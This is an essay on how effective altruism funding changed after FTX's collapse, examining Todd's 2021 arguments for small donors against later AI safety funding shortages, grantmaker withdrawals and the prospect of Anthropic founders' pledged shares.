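In 2021 Todd had also argued that small donors were valuable as insurance. Good Ventures meant to spend its money within a few decades. If FTX's founders did the same and effective altruism turned out to be a fad, there might later be little funding left. Small donors could save now, in an investment account reserved for charity, and give the money if that happened.

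Todd had imagined a slow decline, but FTX collapsed in days. In the 80,000 Hours article, he had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or if a competitor displaced it, but he had not warned of fraud. He also thought that FTX shares and the cryptocurrency Ethereum were perhaps five times as risky as Facebook shares, and advised donors to hold investments that didn't rise and fall with any of them. In 2023 he wrote that the movement would probably have coped if FTX had merely lost 90% of its value, and that the surprise was the alleged fraud and everything going to zero at once. Early in 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had estimated a 1% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year.

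Small donors' savings worked as insurance in the sense that each dollar could do more good after the collapse. If Todd's estimate is right, someone who had kept $1,000 in cash since the summer could now spend it on projects about twice as good. But donors had saved far too little to cover the loss. Much of what Todd had counted for donors other than Good Ventures and FTX was future giving, largely to global health, and nobody had set it aside for an emergency in AI safety or pandemic prevention. Replacing even $70 million of unpaid grants would have taken 70,000 people giving $1,000 each.

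Finding the right projects quickly was also difficult. One reader suggested a public spreadsheet where stranded grantees could describe their work and how much money they needed, so that small donors could pick projects they knew something about. But the reader worried about how such a public, uncoordinated process would go, and thought small donors usually did better by following experienced grantmakers.

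### One billionaire or 5,000 engineers

Todd had also said in 2021 that it was unhealthy for an organisation to get all its money from one foundation. Until at least three large foundations supported each organisation, small donors could help to diversify its funding, but only if they chose where to give independently of the large donors. His own suggestion that busy donors could top up Open Philanthropy's grants does not meet this condition. Donors who follow it add money without making a separate judgement about the organisation, and they have no reason to keep giving if Open Philanthropy stops.

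Days after the collapse, the executive director of One for the World, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, argued that the movement needed more donors at every level. The movement's two main sources of money had depended on two or three volatile assets. More donors would make total funding steadier and leave fewer organisations dependent on one or two grantmakers. The director also wanted more very rich donors, and doubted that small donors could ever supply most of the money. People earning to give had told the director at a 2021 conference that they felt completely undervalued there.

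Todd was not convinced that FTX had shown a need to rely less on billionaires. He already thought more varied funding would be better, but saw the difficulty as the number of donors needed to match one billionaire. He estimated that it would take about 5,000 Google engineers, each giving 30% of their income, which he said was more people than the entire community. By his 2021 count, however, the movement had about 7,400 active members, so 5,000 exceeds only the roughly 2,600 he classed as committed.

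Todd's figure of 5,000 engineers also depends on how rich the billionaire is. If an engineer earns $300,000, a plausible figure that Todd did not give, 30% is $90,000, and 5,000 engineers donate $450 million a year. That is more than the whole movement was giving in early 2020, and only someone with many billions could match it for long. A person who gave away $1 billion evenly over 20 years would donate $50 million a year, as much as about 560 engineers.

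Todd's original claim was about single organisations, so even the larger number does not count against it. Six such engineers could together cover a $500,000 budget, and a group with that support could survive the loss of a foundation even though the movement's total funding still depended on billionaires. A foundation can also stop funding a group when it hasn't lost any money. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave several smaller areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise.

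### Earning to give after Bankman-Fried

FTX's collapse made donations more valuable and discredited the best-known person who had set out to earn money to give away. 80,000 Hours published a list in May 2023 of the changes it had made to its advice. It now presented Bankman-Fried as a negative example of earning to give, said more about the risk of doing harm or being corrupted, and was more sceptical of highly ambitious versions of the strategy, though it did not rule them out. It also told readers to limit the possible damage from a plan before pursuing its benefits.

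Todd drew a similar distinction. He did not think FTX implied much about "moderate" earning to give, such as working as a software engineer and donating part of the salary, and noted that the relative value of donations had risen. He was more doubtful about encouraging people to become billionaires, because that plan put a lot of influence in one person's hands, might attract reckless people and now had a bad track record. His doubts therefore applied mainly to the route that had produced the $16.5 billion, and hardly at all to the small donors he had defended in 2021.

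80,000 Hours also moved founding new projects from its list of priority career paths to a group it described as high-impact but especially competitive. It said that there was less funding after FTX, and that so many people had recently started projects that one more was probably worth less. Two years earlier, Todd had listed founders among the people the movement most needed, because money was so plentiful.

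### How far the money came back

The shortage of capital eased sooner than many people expected. By mid-2023 Meta's shares were at their highest since January 2022, though still 26% below their peak, and Moskovitz's wealth was about $7 billion below its peak. GiveWell's other donors seemed to have grown since 2021, as did Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can. A forum commenter who went through Todd's old table concluded that the total without FTX was probably about the same as in July 2021, which would make it roughly $30 billion.

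In the logarithmic example, $30 billion in hand plus $15 billion in expected gifts makes $45 billion, down from $60 billion before the collapse. The next dollar would be worth only a third more than before, rather than twice as much. But the example assumes a fixed list of projects, and Karnofsky had raised the bar partly because that list was growing. AI alignment was among the fields he named.

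## Giving to AI safety from 2021 to 2026

Todd had two main reasons for rating the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. In *Despite billions of extra funding*, he wrote that problems such as AI safety and catastrophic pandemics were bigger and more neglected than global health. He pointed out that society spent less on reducing existential risks, the threats that could end humanity or ruin its future, than on ice cream. His range also matched the median answer in the 2018 survey, though he admitted that the EA leaders surveyed might lean towards longtermism.

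When a reader asked what he would count as an overwhelming advantage, Todd replied that 10 to 100 times wasn't enough, because a donor who came across an unusually good project in another cause might still do better to fund it. Such exceptions would no longer matter if the advantage were 10,000 times.

Todd's two reasons concern the problem as a whole. A problem can be huge and ignored by most of the world even if the few groups working on it already have all the money they can use.

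### Did AI safety need money in 2021?

The pseudonymous blogger who had disputed Todd's views on funging wrote that the general public neglected AI safety but EA donors did not. To defend a small gift, Todd would have to show that some longtermist groups were short of money, that they would do more or better work with extra money, and that the large donors wouldn't provide it anyway.

One commenter said the accepted view in the field seemed to be that the well-vetted AI safety groups had enough money and the others might do more harm than good, so funders were waiting for more groups to become ready. The commenter could think of exceptions, such as gifted students in poorer countries who wanted to enter the field, but knew of few projects that could take a lot of money immediately. Another reader named Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that worked partly on longtermist questions.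 It wanted to raise $5.4 million by the end of 2022 and thought it could use up to $12.9 million. Major grantmakers had several times given it only 25% to 50% of what it requested.

Some of the best evidence comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes largely about AI. In 2021 he helped decide grants as an invited recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is funded mainly by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen few great opportunities and had been able to fund as many good ones as he found. He is one person with firm opinions, but his experience supports the blogger's view. Rethink Priorities suggests there were exceptions.

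### Angel donors

Todd's third claim, that small donors can sometimes do better than large ones, partly answers this objection. Even if the foundations had funded every well-known group, they would still miss some projects. He compared small donors to "angel" investors, who back a company before venture capital firms put in larger sums. Small donors would find promising projects early, and Open Philanthropy could expand the ones that worked.

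Todd listed several kinds of gift that large donors found difficult. Many political campaigns can't accept more than $5,000 from one person, and lots of small gifts show that an idea has public support. Small donors may know talented people whom the foundations have never met, and could pay for them to change career, go to graduate school or try out a new charity. Some grants are too small to be worth a foundation's time to investigate, and some new problem areas had no specialist grantmaker. Todd added matched gifts after a reader suggested them. The reader estimated that matching offers from Facebook and the donation site Every.org brought EA charities about $1 million a year that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

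Todd also warned that large grantmakers had already considered and rejected many of the organisations that said they needed money, so a donor who picks from those still short of funds is picking partly from the ones grantmakers turned down. Mowshowitz gave similar advice in 2024, suggesting that donors look for projects where they know why nobody else has funded them. If other funders have never heard of the project, the donor has an advantage.

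Most of Todd's list suits people with time or contacts. He particularly encouraged those who might give $100,000 to $2 million a year to specialise in one area and spend a day or two each month on research. For people without much time, he suggested the LTFF or a similar fund. A manager at EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, doubted that ordinary donors had much advantage in backing unusual ideas, because the funds wanted to support such ideas and could pass others to private donors. The manager advised anyone giving less than $500,000 a year to donate to the funds. But one commenter had helped to pay for several projects that grantmakers had passed over, usually because the grantmakers didn't know or trust the people involved and the commenter did.

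### The shortage of 2023

John Wentworth researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In July 2023, he wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked promising people and projects, but that within the past month or two they had begun to lack money. He based this mostly on casual conversations, but someone from the LTFF, which was paying for his work, confirmed in the comments that the fund needed donations.

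Linch Zhang (2023), one of the LTFF's managers, published the figures in August. The fund wanted to award $1 million a month for six months, which came to $6.2 million with running costs of $200,000. It expected $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had offered to add up to $3.5 million, at $2 for every $1 they gave, so this would become $2.1 million and leave the fund $4.1 million short. Another $1.05 million from individuals would use up the rest of the match and bring in $3.15 million. The last $950,000 would have to come from individuals, unmatched, so the fund asked them for a total of $2 million more than it expected.

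Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to support a third to a half of the AI safety projects he had assessed, a much larger share than the fund could afford. By mid-September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang thought at that point that the fund was no longer very short of money for that period, though it could still make good grants with more. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), the fund remained about $450,000 a month below its target.

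Zhang thought FTX's collapse explained much of the fall in donations, because it left other longtermist groups looking for money too. Falling prices of technology shares and cryptocurrencies probably explained some of the rest. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, had also replaced its guaranteed grants with the temporary match, partly because the two organisations wanted more independence from each other. Meanwhile, the LTFF was receiving more good applications, many from people who had just finished MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and wanted to continue their work there.

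FTX had contributed to both the rise in applications and the fall in donations. One of Wentworth's readers recalled that FTX's generous grants, and the promise of more, had encouraged people to start projects and enter the field. Many of those people were still in the field after the money disappeared.

The shortage was probably worst for the small projects that Todd had recommended to angel donors. Another reader calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. Established organisations could apply to Open Philanthropy, but a researcher who needed $20,000 usually depended on the LTFF, which had less money.

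The match also complicates Todd's advice about matched gifts. It appeared to triple a donation, but Open Philanthropy said in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that it would probably have spent the money on other longtermist grants. A $1,000 gift therefore probably moved $2,000 from other longtermist projects to the LTFF's. That does some good if the LTFF's projects are better, but much less than a match from a company that would not otherwise have supported AI safety.

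News of the shortage spread slowly. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), a would-be donor described spending about six months asking people whether to earn to give or do alignment research, none of whom had mentioned that the field was short of money.

### The groups Good Ventures stopped funding

Mowshowitz returned to SFF as a recommender in 2024 and found "an embarrassment of riches". Applications had more than doubled since 2021, their quality was higher, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. Todd was also a recommender that year, and wrote *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) about what he had seen.

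Todd wrote that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several causes and groups, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds might be sentient, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, whose website LessWrong hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Many think tanks outside the United States also received little or nothing from Good Ventures, because they didn't want to appear to be under American influence. Good Ventures did fund non-profits doing technical research, but Todd suspected that it gave them too little, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff for that area.

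He guessed that many organisations in these categories could draw on only about 25% of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did in the SFF round.

A simple example shows how a restriction on one donor could produce a difference of this size. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that Good Ventures controls 75% of the money and that all the other donors support only the groups it won't fund. If those groups have a third of the good projects, their next dollar does

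(1/3 ÷ 1/4) ÷ (2/3 ÷ 3/4) = 1.5

times as much good as the next dollar elsewhere. If they have half of the good projects, the answer is 3. The assumptions are invented, but they show that Todd's range doesn't require Good Ventures to have abandoned most of the field.

SFF had planned to award $5 million to $15 million but awarded more than $19 million. It still couldn't fund everything, and published a list of the organisations that would have received the next $5 million or $10 million. Todd called the list unreliable, since the recommenders had thought less about those grants. He gave his own examples, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks. SFF gave SecureBio's main organisation $250,000, and Todd would have been happy to see it receive $1 million.

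Several of the gaps match what he had predicted in 2021.

| Category in Todd's 2021 list | Gap that he or the LTFF later described |
|---|---|
| Gifts with legal caps | Political campaigns, to which foundations can't contribute |
| People the donor knows | Individuals, and grants that need a quick decision |
| Small grants | New organisations that need less than $250,000 |
| Areas without a grantmaker | Digital sentience and other areas that Good Ventures had left |
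| Matched gifts | Open Philanthropy's temporary match for the LTFF |

Todd again encouraged angel donors to find new organisations and pass them on to Open Philanthropy. But some of the largest funding gaps in 2024 were at organisations that everyone in the field already knew. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, had costs of about $3 million a year. Mowshowitz wrote that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund it even though the foundation's recommenders considered it highly effective. This weakens Todd's earlier warning about rejected projects, because a donor can infer much less about the quality of the work from a foundation's refusal if the foundation has stopped funding the whole category.

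FTX's collapse was still causing difficulties two years later. Lightcone, which FTX had sued, found it very hard to raise money until the case ended in a costly settlement. Good Ventures' withdrawal can explain why some groups faced a higher bar for funding than others, whereas a general loss of money would have raised the bar for everyone. The growth of the field explains why the pressure continued even though SFF's yearly grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Nobody has worked out how much of the shortage each cause produced, but by late 2024 Good Ventures' withdrawal and the field's growth seem to have mattered more than FTX.

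### The money arrives

Todd expected other donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. This largely happened for technical research. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its technical AI safety grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. FAR.AI, a research group that Todd had considered underfunded, received more than $30 million from several donors, and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. Data on total AI safety spending are so poor that the estimate by the head of the funding platform Manifund (2025) ranged from roughly $100 million to $500 million a year.

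A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that the impact per dollar of its technical grants had stayed about the same during this expansion. This is good evidence for Todd's view that funders with more money would not suddenly run out of worthwhile research to support, although it is the foundation's judgement of its own grants and applies to 2025, when the field was much larger than in 2021. Mowshowitz also found even more strong applications to SFF that year, and wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many applicants were growing beyond what SFF could support.

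With so much money available, people began to describe the problem as a shortage of staff to give it away. Coefficient Giving had only three grant investigators on its technical team in late 2025, and one of its employees thought there were 30 to 60 serious evaluators of AI safety grants worldwide. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a sceptic replied that they could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. If so, a donor who trusted any of them didn't need to wait for an evaluator.

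Employees of AI companies have also started to make their own donations. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes how one donor sold some shares in OpenAI and gave away about $360,000, more than ten times as much as in any earlier year. The donor first tried to give on behalf of the whole AI safety community, then switched to projects they personally were unusually excited about. This is close to what Todd meant by an angel donor.

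Far more money may come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 2.4 times the total Todd counted for all of effective altruism in July 2021. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026) expected in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

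Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). The pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private share price, up $33 billion in roughly a month, and its value could fall as fast. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, noted that the public benefit fund and the company's match for employees' gifts, which can reach $3 for every $1, also depend on the share price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

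### The 2021 question again

The expected money has revived the doubts that Todd tried to answer in 2021. Even a tenth of the founders' pledge, $11 billion, would pay for 22 years of AI safety work at the top of Manifund's range. Because Todd counts expected future donations, the pledge lowers the value of a small gift once people expect the founders to keep it, even if they haven't given anything yet.

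It also makes early gifts more attractive than later ones. A donor who saves $1,000 until 2028 may find that someone much richer has already funded the best projects. But people who counted on FTX's money in 2022 made expensive mistakes. One forum commenter recalled that many people who had been donating from their salaries quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations, then had to compete for the remaining funds.

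The LTFF, Todd's standard suggestion for a busy donor, is closing. Its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others made AI safety grants when it began in 2017, but several funders now run large programmes. They also had other work they considered more valuable, and had found unusual grants legally awkward to make. About a quarter of the remaining $3.7 million will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will take applications for small, early-stage projects at any time. Most of the rest will go through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme whose first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz. Someone with $1,000 and no time for research can still give to a fund, but the successor has no track record yet.

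Others now advise small donors to leave research to the large funders. *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) recommends giving to American lobbying groups instead, which many foundations can't support and whose donors get no tax deduction. According to the post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. The gap in spending doesn't show what another $1,000 would achieve. Some of the recommended groups also have little use for small donations. One started with $20 million from Anthropic, and another accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more. A commenter added that charities that campaign publicly on AI risk were also short of money, so donors shouldn't consider only the lobbying groups.

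Election campaigns fit Todd's original list better, because the legal cap on donations stops a billionaire from giving a candidate more than a well-paid engineer can. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees had made 302 political donations by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, or about $2,900 each. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. Many of the Anthropic donations went to candidates who favoured stricter rules for AI.

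Mowshowitz's advice in 2025 still relied on local knowledge, but he also objected to thinking only about what one more dollar can do. He argued that if every donor waits to be the funder of last resort, charities learn to put their best work at risk when they ask for money, and those that budget carefully lose out. This is a problem for Todd's approach if many donors follow it, because a general habit of funding only the most endangered projects might change how charities behave, even though one person's $1,000 won't.

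The new money has also revived an older argument about how wealth affects the movement. The forum writer jenn, in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), recalled that in early 2022 people had worried about applicants who pretended to share the movement's aims in order to get grants. FTX collapsed before they had settled how to respond. One reader thought it was unrealistic to expect AI billionaires to hand their money to the community, since most rich donors control their own giving. Others were more concerned about conflicts of interest. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares have a financial reason not to support campaigns to pause AI development, and charities that hope for their money may avoid the subject. One commenter suggested that charities limit the share of their budgets that comes from such donors, and that those working on AI policy refuse major gifts from them. Charities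 that did so would need other donors, including small ones with no stake in an AI company.
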